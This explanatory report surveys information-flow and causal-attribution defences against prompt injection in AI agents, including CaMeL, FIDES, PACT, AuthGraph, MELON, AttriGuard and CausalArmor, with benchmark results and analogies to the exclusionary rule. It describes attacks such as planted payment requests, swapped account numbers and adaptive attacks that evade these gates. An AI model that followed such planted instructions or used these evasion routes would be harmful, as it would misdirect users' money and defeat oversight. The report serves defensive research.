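Information-flow systems label each piece of data according to who could have written it, carry the labels through every step, and check them before a sensitive tool call runs. They also control which model reads the data, and several have a model plan the whole task before any model reads untrusted text such as an email. These measures stop nearly all the attacks in standard tests, but they also block a good deal of legitimate work.

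### Labels and how they combine

Dorothy Denning's 1976 lattice model of information-flow control gives every value a security class and lets information move between classes only in permitted directions. Some work in this field protects secrets, while work following Kenneth Biba protects integrity, or trustworthiness. Girrens and Wang summarize Biba's rule as a ban on low-integrity data influencing actions that require higher-integrity inputs.

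The simplest integrity lattice has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. Information may flow from T to U but not back. When a program computes something from several inputs, the result takes the least trusted label among them. This operation is the join, written ⊔:

$$T \sqcup T = T \qquad T \sqcup U = U \qquad U \sqcup U = U$$

In the invoice example, the user's request is trusted (T) and the supplier's email is untrusted (U), so a summary of the email is also U, however carefully the model wrote it. The rule is deliberately pessimistic so that nobody has to work out whether the email affected the summary. It also prevents laundering, in which data becomes trusted merely by passing through a tool or a summary that checked nothing.

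*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes more detailed labels. An integrity label lists everyone who could have written a value, and combining two values merges their lists. A secrecy label lists the permitted readers, and combining two values keeps only the readers on both lists. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

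A policy is a condition on these labels that ordinary code checks just before a tool call. Costa and colleagues give two basic examples. A consequential action may run only if the decision to call the tool and all of its arguments are trusted:

$$\ell_f \sqcup \ell_1 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n = T$$

Here $\ell_f$ is the label on the choice of tool and $\ell_1$ to $\ell_n$ are the labels on its arguments. The other policy allows data to leave only if every recipient is permitted to read it. This limits what an injection can leak but doesn't prevent the injection.

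### Noninterference

The formal goal behind these labels is noninterference: changing the untrusted inputs must not change the trusted outputs. Let $x$ be the trusted inputs, let $u$ and $u'$ be any two versions of the untrusted inputs, and let $P_T$ be the trusted part of what the agent does. Then

$$P_T(x,u) = P_T(x,u') \quad \text{for all } x, u, u'$$

Suppose $x$ is "pay the invoice", $u$ is an honest email, and $u'$ is the same email with a planted request for a second payment. If the list of payments is a trusted output, it must be the same for $u$ and $u'$. Whatever the attacker writes can affect only outputs labeled U, such as the wording of a summary.

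A language model's output is partly random, so for an agent the equation has to compare probabilities. Each trusted outcome must be as likely with $u$ as with $u'$.

Full noninterference would rule out many useful tasks. For example, an agent that pays the amount on an invoice violates noninterference if the amount counts as a trusted output, because a different invoice should lead to a different payment. Practical systems therefore let untrusted data determine some parts of an action, or allow exceptions. They differ mainly in which parts they let it determine and which exceptions they allow.

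### CaMeL and the invoice

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is probably the best-known system of this kind. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it extends a design he proposed in 2023. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. For the invoice task, the program might look like this:

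```
email = get_latest_email(sender="supplier")
invoice = ask_quarantined_model("Extract the amount and account", email)
send_money(recipient=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
```

The planning model writes all three lines before the interpreter opens the email. The planning model never receives the amount or the account number, and refers to them only by name. The interpreter then fetches the email, labels its contents as untrusted, and passes them to the quarantined model, which returns an amount and an account number.

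Even if the planted request for a second payment completely controls the quarantined model's output, that model has no payment tool and the program contains only one payment, so the second payment never happens. Stopping this attack requires no labels, because the plan was complete before any model read the email.

If the attacker instead changes the account number on the invoice, separating the models doesn't help, because the plan runs as written and sends the money to the attacker. Willison credits the DeepMind researchers with finding this flaw in his original design. In their example, a user asks to send Bob a document, and Bob's address comes from meeting notes that an attacker could alter.

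CaMeL attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value to record where it came from and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a CaMeL policy as a Python function that receives the proposed call, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. A cautious payment policy would require a trusted recipient, so if the account number came from an email, the interpreter would block the payment or ask the user to approve it.

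It would do the same with an honest invoice. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' sample rules is stricter and forbids a payment if untrusted data contributed to either the recipient or the amount. In this task it contributed to both. The agent could complete the task if its plan took the account number from a vendor register that the user controls, and if the policy accepted an untrusted amount up to some limit. Somebody still has to decide which parts of the payment the email may determine, since the labels only show where each part came from.

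*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) examines the two injections that succeeded in CaMeL's own evaluation on the AgentDojo benchmark. In one, the user told the agent to make a payment according to a document that the attacker controlled. CaMeL's threat model excludes such cases. In the other, the agent only quoted a hotel review that contained the text the benchmark was checking for.

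The effect on ordinary tasks is less clear. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent. But when Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, it completed about 70% of them with its policies off and 37.5% with them on. They also cite another group's finding that CaMeL completed 7 of 21 Slack tasks with its policies on. "Comparable" therefore seems to describe CaMeL with its policies off, but CaMeL needs them on to stop the swapped account number.

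### FIDES

In FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, the planning model proposes one tool call at a time and sees the results, as in an ordinary agent, except that the software replaces any untrusted field with a placeholder. The model might see an email's date but only a placeholder for its body. This lets the model adapt its plan to whatever trusted information comes back.

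The planning model can pass a placeholder to another tool without reading the text it stands for. If the user asks for the top three emails as a Slack message, the choice of tool and recipient stays trusted, while the message is untrusted. The planning model can also have a quarantined model summarize the emails and receive the summary as another placeholder. If the planning model instead opens a placeholder and reads the text, the whole conversation becomes untrusted from then on, and the policy blocks most consequential actions.

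Some tasks need only a small fact from the untrusted text. Suppose the user asks the agent to check recent emails for a meeting request and add any it finds to the calendar. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to true or false, and the planning model reads only that answer. An attacker who controls the emails controls one bit, which is too little to carry an instruction. With a choice among $n$ options, the attacker controls at most $\log_2 n$ bits. Because of this limit, a policy can permit an action that depends on such an answer.

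A premise attack can succeed with a single bit. If the task depends on whether the supplier's trade licence is current, a false web page only has to produce the answer "true". Limiting the answer to one bit prevents the page from changing the task, but the answer can still be wrong.

In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent, 21 against FIDES without its policy checks, and none against FIDES with them. These counts leave out cases where the researchers thought the benchmark had misjudged the outcome or the policy permitted the action. Task completion without an attack was as follows:

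| Environment | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, one label for the conversation | FIDES with checks | Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

On average, FIDES scores about 8 percentage points higher than a basic agent with the same kind of checks, but far lower than an agent with no checks. On travel tasks it did worse than the basic agent, partly because GPT-4o handled the placeholders badly. Using OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's score on those tasks from 41% to 68%.

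The perfect security score is less impressive than it looks, because AgentDojo has no labels and the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's injections used it. A company deploying the system wouldn't know where attacks would arrive.

Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. It prevents an agent from copying secret data directly to where outsiders can see it, but an outsider might still learn something from which tools the agent calls. The researchers argue that full noninterference would be too restrictive because it would in effect ban publicly visible actions once the agent had read anything confidential.

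### What the LLMbda calculus proves

Garby and colleagues prove noninterference for LLMbda, a small language for writing agents in which every value and the conversation with the model have labels. A program can open a separate conversation for untrusted text and discard it afterwards, so programmers can write CaMeL's separation of models themselves instead of having it built in. The proof covers every LLMbda program that makes no exceptions to the labels, including agents that write and run their own code, and has been verified by Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

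A proof is useful partly because tracking is easy to get slightly wrong. Garby and colleagues found two ways CaMeL could leak secrets. First, CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a step that depends on a secret changes it. But if the secret causes the program to skip that step, the variable stays public, and anyone who sees its unchanged value learns something about the secret. Second, CaMeL retries failed plans from outside the part of the system that tracks labels. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret one bit at a time.

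The LLMbda theorem has to allow for runs that never finish, since an attacker may be able to make an agent stop. Let $\mu$ and $\nu$ give the probability of each trusted outcome under two versions of the untrusted input. Each may add up to less than 1, because some runs produce no outcome. The theorem states that they are compatible, which means that some third set of probabilities $\omega$ is at least as large as both for every outcome $q$ and adds up to no more than 1:

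$$\mu(q) \le \omega(q), \quad \nu(q) \le \omega(q) \quad \text{for every } q, \qquad \sum_q \omega(q) \le 1$$

If every run finishes, $\mu$ and $\nu$ must be identical. Otherwise, the attacker can only prevent actions. Suppose that with an honest email, the agent makes exactly one payment in every run, to the account in the vendor register. Then $\omega$ assigns all its probability to that payment, so a poisoned email may cause some runs to end without a payment but can never cause a payment to somebody else.

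This guarantee holds even if an attacker controls everything the model writes, because the resulting code still has to pass the label checks inside the tools. But the proof takes the developer's labels and checks as given. If the developer labels the mailbox as trusted, or leaves the check out of the payment tool, the theorem still holds but doesn't protect the user. Garby and colleagues also acknowledge that their formal model treats tools and data sources as part of the program, whereas a real bank or mail server is outside it.

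They used the language to build an agent called Randori and tested it on the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo. Randori first runs its plan in an artificial copy of the environment, so that it can correct mistakes without reading untrusted error messages. Each agent attempted each task three times without an attack, and the table shows how many of these 48 runs it completed. Endorsement, in the second row, means deliberately marking untrusted data as trusted.

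| Agent | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 36 | 36 | 31 |
| Randori without endorsement | not tested | 30 | 26 |
| CaMeL, policies off | 32 | not tested | 34 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 18 | not tested | 18 |

Two injections succeeded against Randori in 1,296 runs under attack. Five succeeded against CaMeL in 622 completed runs with its policies off, and none in 588 with them on.

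Randori appears to avoid most of the downside of CaMeL's policies, but with only 16 tasks, the 95% confidence intervals extend roughly 20 to 27 percentage points either way. Randori also enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the language.

The attack results show how much of the security comes from planning first. In 97 of the 144 task and attack combinations, the attack needs a tool or file that a plan for the user's task would not normally include. Garby and colleagues point out that a high security score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well labels work, unless researchers report the other 47 combinations separately.

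### From whole calls to single arguments

A policy that allows or blocks a tool call as a whole is often too coarse. In *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to their boss. The page has to determine the body of the email but must not determine the recipient. Blocking every call that contains untrusted data prevents the task, while allowing such calls lets the page redirect the email.

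Their system, PACT, gives every argument one of six roles: target, command, credential, content, selector or control. Each role has a minimum level of trust. Before a call runs, PACT checks that

$$\tau(v_i) \ge \tau_i^{\min} \quad \text{for every argument } i$$

where $\tau(v_i)$ is the trust level of the value and $\tau_i^{\min}$ is the minimum for its role. An email body is content, so it can come from a web page. A recipient is a target, so it can't. PACT also keeps a list of every source that contributed to a value, and the list can only grow as the agent combines values.

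CaMeL's policies can inspect each argument's tags, and Costa and colleagues describe a FIDES policy that requires a trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted message. Fan and colleagues therefore understate both systems when they present them as judging whole calls. PACT's main contribution is probably its standard set of roles and the software that assigns them by reading a tool's description, so that nobody has to write a policy for each tool by hand.

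On the three strongest of the five models they tested, PACT stopped all 27 AgentDojo injection tasks:

| Model | No defence | CaMeL | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% |

The percentages are the share of legitimate tasks completed. PACT recovers roughly half or more of the task completion lost under CaMeL, but the evidence on security is limited. The undefended models already resisted 24 to 26 of the 27 injections, so PACT's perfect score is an improvement of only one to three attacks per model. For the other two models, the paper gives PACT's security as 96.3% in the text and 100% in a table.

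Automatic labelling is the weak point. On 20 real tools, PACT's software assigned the right role 87.1% of the time and the right origin 77.4% of the time. The software is meant to choose the more cautious label when unsure, so many errors only block a legitimate action. The dangerous errors label a tool's output as more trustworthy than it is, and Fan and colleagues call these the most important remaining failure.

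AuthGraph, the system described in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026), uses a planning model that sees only the user's request and the list of tools. The model writes down which tool may supply each sensitive argument in a tool call. When a user asks for a flight and a hotel, for example, the flight code has to come from the flight search. If a hotel listing contains a planted flight code and the agent tries to book that flight, the checker looks for the code in the flight search results, doesn't find it, and blocks the booking.

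This is more permissive than requiring trusted data, because an authorized source can be untrusted, as flight search results are. It would let the agent pay an honest invoice if the supplier's email was the authorized source for the account number. It would also let the agent pay an attacker who had changed the number in that email. AuthGraph's threat model explicitly excludes attacks that corrupt the authorized source.

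With GPT-4o, AuthGraph reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 40% to 1% and completed 76% of tasks. On AgentDyn, the newer benchmark in which agents need help from third-party instructions, it reduced the rate from 39% to 2% and completed 51% of tasks. These are good results. In the same paper, AuthGraph also completed more tasks than CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini (69% against 48%), but the two systems offer different guarantees.

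Tracking where an argument's characters came from can also miss the attacker's influence. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, points out that a tool's name may come from a trusted registry even though an untrusted error log caused the agent to choose that tool. The paper's system, CXI, therefore records what influenced each sensitive field and, separately, what influenced the decision to make or retry the call. In the invoice example, a second payment to the supplier's correct account would go to a trusted recipient but still lack authority. In 400 test runs on code repositories, CXI completed 231 tasks safely and let through no unauthorized field, effect or call.

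### Keeping labels between sessions

A label is useful only while it stays with the data. In Girrens and Wang's two-day invoice example, an agent that stores Monday's account number without its label has no reason to distrust it on Tuesday.

Their system, SPA, stores each result with its label. On Tuesday, the planning model receives only a description of the stored item, for instance that it is an invoice from this supplier. The model writes a complete plan, and the software checks the labels before any tool runs. The interpreter then retrieves the account number with Monday's label still attached. SPA never shows tool results to the planning model and never lets it revise a rejected plan, because repeated revisions could give an attacker a way to influence it.

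SPA reduced attack success to zero on AgentDojo and to 0.2% on a version with several linked requests. The label checks also reduced task completion, from 53.0% to 29.0% on the original benchmark and from 62.5% to 35.3% on the linked version. With the checks on, SPA still retrieved stored results 89.9% of the time when later requests needed them. Most of the losses came from plans that used untrusted tool results in actions requiring trusted data, and many legitimate tasks involve doing this.

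Coding agents also need labels on files. They often work through a shell, which runs typed commands, and a short command can start programs that read and change many files. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a shell that tracks which files and websites a command reads and combines their labels. It does this while the command runs instead of trying to predict the command's effects. It holds file changes in a separate layer until the command finishes and a policy check has passed. It checks network requests before sending them, because sent data can't be taken back. Each file keeps its label, so an agent that opens it next week inherits the same restrictions.

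Kim and colleagues' system, Flowsh, asks the user for approval when it finds a violation. Compared with a permissive sandbox that asked about every action it could not guarantee to be safe, Flowsh made 5.8 times fewer requests per completed task on office-type work and 22.5 times fewer on a programming benchmark. Its task completion rates were also lower, by 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points respectively. Without any approvals, none of the 19 attack cases succeeded. The reduction in requests matters because people stop reading approval prompts. Kim and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that users approve about 93% of the permission prompts in its coding agent.

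Labels can also disappear when one agent instructs another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes how an agent running CaMeL can put a value from a tool result into the instruction it writes for a second agent. The second agent's planning model, which is supposed to see only trusted requests, then receives untrusted text. The paper proposes extending CaMeL to pass such values separately from the instruction, with their labels attached.

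### Label creep, and plans that depend on reading

Under the join rule, combining data can never make it more trusted. Once an agent has read one email, everything it writes is untrusted, and after a long session it holds almost no trusted data. Researchers call this label creep. It explains why the basic agent in the FIDES tests went from completing 93.3% of Slack tasks to 20.0% when it had one label for the whole conversation.

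Placeholders are one remedy, because text that never enters the conversation doesn't affect its label. Flowsh reduces the problem by counting only the files a command opens, not every file it could have opened. Costa and colleagues also describe a method that finds which messages influenced a model's answer, then regenerates the answer from those messages alone so that it carries only their labels. RTBAS has a model judge which data mattered, or infers it from the model's internal attention. This blocks fewer tasks, but the labels are then only as reliable as the estimate, which attackers can also try to manipulate.

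Better labels don't help when the agent can't choose its next step without reading untrusted text. If there are only a few possible next steps, the planning model can write a branch for each in advance, as SPA's planning language allows. FIDES can request an answer from a fixed list. AuthGraph can extend its plan partway through the task, adding only the permissions the new steps need.

None of these works well for a request such as "read this file and follow its instructions". AgentDojo has a banking task of this type, for which CaMeL's planning model wrote a program that reads the file and calls whichever tool the file names. The program was complete before the file was read, but it let the file's author make every later decision. Two attacks succeeded this way with the policies off.

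The user in that task has arguably given the file authority to direct the payment, so an attacker who replaces the file exploits a permission the user granted. Both successful attacks on Randori involved a similar task. Garby and colleagues found that the few remaining failures of four systems were all either like this or cases where the benchmark misclassified harmless quoted text. They conclude that information-flow defences have reached their limit there.

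### Endorsement

Endorsement, which marks untrusted data as trusted, is the usual way to make a necessary exception. In LLMbda it is an explicit command in the program, so a reviewer can find every place where it happens. Garby and colleagues give the example of an agent that sorts incoming email into a few fixed categories and puts the category in the subject line of its reply. The email tool requires a trusted subject, so the program endorses the category after checking that it is one of the fixed options. An attacker might still get the wrong category chosen, but can't put their own text in the subject line.

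They also prove that secrecy labels keep their full protection no matter how freely a program endorses untrusted data. An attacker who exploits a careless endorsement may therefore cause a wrong payment but won't gain a way to extract confidential files.

In Randori's results, endorsement adds five or six completed runs out of 48. Both successful attacks also depended on endorsement, and they failed when the agent couldn't endorse the file. Randori lets the planning model insert endorsements before any untrusted data arrives, so an attacker can't request one, but Garby and colleagues concede that nothing stops the model from endorsing too much.

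Other systems restrict where endorsed data can go. In PACT, a trusted procedure can issue a certificate that lets a value fill one role, while the value's original sources stay on record. For the invoice, that procedure might compare the account number in the email with the vendor register. CXI allows a file path from an untrusted log to fill the file path field and no other. This prevents what Santos-Grueiro calls "authority laundering", where a value that should serve only as evidence gains the power to select or approve an action.

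Such a certificate is only as reliable as the procedure behind it. Comparing an account number with a register is a relevant check, but confirming that it has the right number of digits shows almost nothing, since the attacker's account number would pass too.

### Who writes the policies

CaMeL's designers acknowledge that users have to write and maintain security policies. Willison worries about this too, because he has trouble thinking through such policies himself after two decades in the field. Girrens and Wang add that CaMeL's guarantee depends on every tool policy being correct and complete, whereas a lattice applies one rule everywhere. With a lattice, someone still has to label the data sources and decide how much trust each tool requires.

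PACT and AuthGraph use language models for part of this work. This is reasonable when the model sees only tool descriptions and the user's request, but the model can produce a wrong policy even without an attack.

Some requirements also can't be checked by looking at a single tool call. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket closed or escalated before the agent finishes. Their extension of CaMeL examines the whole plan before any tool runs. If it finds a path that breaks a rule, it describes that path to the planning model, which can repair the plan. The checker simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

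Policies also leave gaps, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists three: CaMeL treats the user's initial prompt as trusted, an attacker may still manipulate the output, and side channels such as timing can reveal information. The first gap could easily matter in practice, because people often paste text from emails and web pages into their prompts.

### How this differs from exclusion in court

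These systems work more like excluding evidence than telling a jury to disregard it, because the planning model never receives the untrusted text. Rule 103(d) is similarly meant to keep inadmissible evidence from reaching the jury. The join rule resembles Rule 805, since both require every link in a chain to qualify. These comparisons are only explanatory and don't appear in the papers on these systems.

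CaMeL can use material that its planning model never sees. The model decides to pay "the amount on the invoice", and the interpreter fills in the number. A jury doing the same would award the sum in a sealed envelope without opening it. Courts have no real use for such a procedure, because a jury is supposed to decide whether the sum is right.

An integrity label records only who could have written the data, whereas hearsay exceptions mostly depend on reasons to think a statement is reliable, such as a clerk's duty to keep an accurate log. An out-of-date account number in the vendor register is therefore trusted, even though the correct number in an honest supplier's email is not. A policy that accepts only the licensing authority's register as proof of the supplier's trade licence excludes all web pages, true or false, and lets through any mistake in the register.

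A label also does not record whether the untrusted text affected the action. If a model reads an email and then proposes the same payment it would have proposed without it, the join rule still marks that payment as untrusted.

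## Can a gate ask whether untrusted text caused the action?

A gate can test whether untrusted text caused an action by running the agent's model again with part of its input removed or rewritten. If the proposed action changes, that part probably helped cause it. Three published defences work roughly this way, and they stop nearly all the attacks in standard tests. But knowing what caused an action doesn't show whether the user permitted it, because a legitimate invoice also causes a payment.

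American courts face similar causal questions when the police obtain evidence illegally. The papers on these defences don't make this comparison, which is only an aid to explanation here.

### Evidence from an illegal search

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. Under the exclusionary rule, courts often refuse to consider evidence that the police obtained by violating it, including later evidence that the violation led to, which lawyers call the "fruit of the poisonous tree". In 1963 the Supreme Court applied the rule to spoken statements. Landynski's encyclopedia entry *Wong Sun v. United States* explains that prosecutors could not use an incriminating statement that came directly from a suspect's unlawful arrest, but could use one that another suspect made when he returned voluntarily several days after his release. The Court also excluded narcotics as evidence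 against one defendant because the police had found them through "exploitation of that illegality" (quoted in Casebriefs).

The exclusionary rule exists chiefly to deter police misconduct. The evidence it excludes is often reliable, since an illegal search can still find real drugs in a suspect's pocket. Justice Thomas wrote in *Utah v. Strieff* that courts do not apply the rule when the harm from excluding evidence outweighs the deterrent benefit. A provenance gate is meant to prevent harmful actions, and it is unlikely to deter an anonymous attacker. The rule is therefore a poor argument for blocking an agent's actions, but its limits are a good guide to the different meanings of "caused".

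In *Utah v. Strieff* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court listed three limits that concern causation. One is the independent source doctrine, which lets a court admit evidence that the police also obtained from a separate, lawful source. In *Murray v. United States* (1988), federal agents entered a warehouse illegally and later searched it with a warrant. The Court held that evidence the agents first discovered during the illegal entry was admissible if the later search was wholly independent of that entry. It sent the case back because the trial court had not found that the agents would have sought a warrant without the earlier entry.

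Inevitable discovery, which the Supreme Court recognized in *Nix v. Williams* (1984), covers evidence that the police would have found even without the violation. Suppose an officer illegally opens a suspect's bag an hour before jail staff would have listed its contents in a routine inventory. No second, lawful discovery happens, so the court has to decide whether one would have.

Attenuation applies when the connection between the violation and the evidence is remote. In *Strieff*, an officer stopped a man unlawfully, discovered a valid warrant for his arrest, arrested him and found methamphetamine, according to the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*. The Supreme Court allowed the evidence. The unlawful stop clearly contributed to the discovery, so the issue was whether the link was strong enough to justify excluding the evidence. *What Remains of the Exclusionary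 Rule?* describes this as proximate causation, a legal test of whether a cause is close enough to its result. Thomas presented a weak link as one case in which the harm from excluding evidence outweighs the deterrent benefit.

An agent's payment has something like an independent source if the account number in an email also appears in the user's vendor register. The case resembles inevitable discovery if the agent would have made the same payment without the email, and attenuation if the email contributed only slightly. Engineers can rerun the model without the email in a few seconds, which gives them an advantage over judges, who can't rerun the warehouse investigation without the illegal entry.

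### MELON removes the user's request

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether untrusted text would produce an action without the user's request. Before a proposed tool call runs, MELON gives the model a second prompt that keeps the tool results but replaces the user's task with a neutral one, such as summarizing the content and carrying out any instructions in it. If the model proposes a similar call in response, MELON treats the original call as independent of the user's request and stops the agent.

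In the invoice example, the agent would probably follow the planted request in the masked run and propose a second payment. It proposes the same payment in the original run, so MELON stops the agent. With an honest email, the agent should only summarize the invoice in the masked run, and the $840 payment goes ahead. But many honest invoices contain a line such as "please pay this account by Friday". The agent might follow that line in the masked run, and MELON would then block a payment the user had requested.

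The two runs can also differ in timing, because the original agent may finish the user's task before starting the attacker's. MELON therefore keeps every tool call from the masked runs and compares each new call the original agent proposes with all of them. It ignores the text around the calls. When Zhu and colleagues compared complete replies instead, attack success with GPT-4o rose from 0.95% to 17.33%, because the two runs could word their replies differently while making the same harmful call.

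When no attack was present, MELON raised false alarms on nine of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with GPT-4o. In all nine, the user asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms point to real security risks, because nobody has verified the instructions.

They also examined 66 attacks that got past MELON on three models. About 73% of these achieved their goal through the agent's written answer, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase. MELON can't detect such attacks because it checks only tool calls.

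The paper's title calls the defence "provable", but the proof covers a version that averages the results of many masked runs, each with a different neutral task. It shows that errors become exponentially rarer as the number of runs grows, provided the runs make mistakes independently. That assumption is doubtful because the runs use the same model and contain the same planted text, so an attack that evades one will probably evade many others.

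### AttriGuard and the invoice

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, keep the user's request and weaken the untrusted text instead. They want to know whether the agent would still propose a call if the text supplied the same information but had no power to command. They define the "control effect" of the untrusted text on a call $c$ as

$$\text{CE}(c) = \log p(c) - \log p_0(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the probability that the agent proposes the call after reading the original text, and $p_0(c)$ is the probability after it reads an ideal version containing only information. Suppose the original email makes the second payment 60% likely, and the weakened version makes it 2% likely. The control effect is log 30, or about 3.4. If the probability of the $840 payment falls only from 95% to 90%, its control effect is about 0.05. These numbers are invented, and commercial models usually don't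 reveal the real ones, so AttriGuard checks whether a call survives a rerun.

For the invoice, the check would go roughly like this:

1. The agent reads the email and proposes the $840 payment and the second payment. AttriGuard holds both.
2. A separate language model rewrites the email. It turns code-like structures into ordinary sentences and commands into reports, so "send the balance to this account" becomes "the text states that the balance should go to this account". Both account numbers stay in.
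3. The agent's model receives the same history with the rewritten email in place of the original, and proposes its next calls again. Suppose it now proposes only the $840 payment.
4. The original $840 call matches exactly, so it runs. The second payment uses a tool that appears in the rerun, but with different arguments, so another model judges whether the call fits the user's request. If the judge rejects it, the agent receives an empty result and a warning to concentrate on the user's task.

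The judge matters here because both calls use the payment tool. If the planted line had told the agent to delete a file, AttriGuard could have blocked that call without the judge, because the rerun contained no deletion.

The result is much worse if the attacker changes the account number on the invoice. The rewriting preserves the number because the task needs it, so both runs propose the same payment to the attacker. Because the two proposals match exactly, the gate allows the payment without consulting the judge. A false web page about the supplier's trade licence would probably get through too, since a sentence such as "The text states that the licence is current" contains no command but still gives the agent a reason to pay.

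AttriGuard uses the rewritten text only for checking, and the agent continues to work from the original. When GPT-4.1-mini worked directly from rewritten text, it completed 61.8% of tasks, compared with 70.6% in AttriGuard's normal setup. The rewriting also has to be fairly aggressive. Attack success rose from zero to 12.2% when the rewriting flattened code-like structures but left commands as commands.

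He and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how AttriGuard worked and could try up to 200 times in each of 61 cases. These attacks succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.8% with Llama 3.3 70B. MELON had stopped every fixed attack in the same cases on Gemini, but attacks of this kind beat it in 82.0% of them. Every successful attack on AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. The attacker dropped the command and only hinted that the site had more information. Visiting it then looked like a sensible part of the user's task, so the agent made the call again in the rerun and AttriGuard allowed it.

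### CausalArmor compares influences

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measure how strongly each part of the input supports a consequential action, such as sending money. They remove the user's request from the input, put it back, and then do the same with each untrusted passage. For an input $C$, a part $X$ and a proposed action $Y$ that is $|Y|$ tokens long, the score is

$$\bar\Delta_X(Y) = \frac{\log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X)}{|Y|}$$

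where $C \setminus X$ is the input without that part. A high score means that the action becomes much less likely when the part is missing. In the default setting, CausalArmor flags any untrusted passage that scores higher than the user's request. A smaller model calculates the scores, since commercial services typically don't provide the necessary probabilities.

When CausalArmor flags a passage, another model removes instructions from it while trying to keep the facts that the user's task needs, and the agent then chooses its action again. CausalArmor also hides the reasoning the agent has written since it read the passage, because the agent may have written that it must make the second payment and could follow that note even after the planted line is gone. When this reasoning was left visible, the average attack success rate rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

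All three defences faced an AgentDojo attack in which the planted text poses as an important message from the user. Their reported results were:

| Defence and model | Attack success, without and with the defence | Tasks completed in the absence of attacks, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| MELON, GPT-4o | 51.0%, 1.0% | 80.4%, 68.0% |
| AttriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.0%, 0% | 57.6%, 67.4% |
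| CausalArmor, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.5%, 0.6% | 53.6%, 56.3% |
| CausalArmor, Gemini 3 Pro | 5.1%, 0.1% | 92.8%, 86.6% |

The figures come from separate studies with somewhat different cases, so small differences between rows mean little. AttriGuard's higher task completion didn't carry over to Llama 3.3 70B, where completion fell from 59.8% to 54.4%.

CausalArmor's strongest result was on DoomArena, a benchmark in which an attacking model can read the conversation and edit the agent's database while the agent works. The attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro fell from 88.9% to 3.7%, while task completion in attack-free tests fell from 73.6% to 71.0%.

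Removing one passage at a time can fail when an outcome has more than one sufficient cause, a problem the exclusionary rule also faces. If two emails contain the same planted command, deleting either may change very little because the other remains. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could in theory spread influence so thinly that no passage exceeds the threshold. They think this would be difficult in ordinary language, because an attack usually needs some decisive instruction, and suggest that future systems test groups of passages together.

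### A permitted payment can look like an attack

CausalArmor's measurement can make the email containing the honest invoice appear to have taken control of a payment that the user ordered. The account number appears only in the email, so deleting the email leaves the model almost no chance of producing the right digits, and the email gets a very high score. Deleting the user's request may reduce that chance less, because the invoice also contains a request for payment.

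*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general objection. In its example, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice, and the agent looks up her account number. The lookup has to influence the transfer because the agent needs that number. But the user chose Alice, and the lookup tool has no authority to choose somebody else. A measure of influence shows that the tool affected the transfer, but not whether it exceeded its authority.

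They first examined 29 consequential decisions in benchmark tasks that involved no attack. When the user supplied the needed value, the user's request had more influence than the untrusted text in 75.0% of cases. When the agent had to get the value from a tool, the request had more influence in only 16.7%. The comparison includes only eight decisions of one kind and eleven of the other, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 16 to 94 percentage points.

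Those tasks also differed in other ways, so the researchers built 24 matched cases involving payments, emails, calendar invitations and Slack accounts. In each case they moved one value, such as Alice's account number, from the user's request to a legitimate tool result. The permission, the value, the action and its intended effect stayed the same. But in all 24 cases the score moved towards the range typical of attacks, with either Llama 3.3 70B or Gemma 3 12B as the scoring model. At CausalArmor's default threshold, the change turned "allow" into "flag" in 20 cases with Llama and 18 with Gemma.

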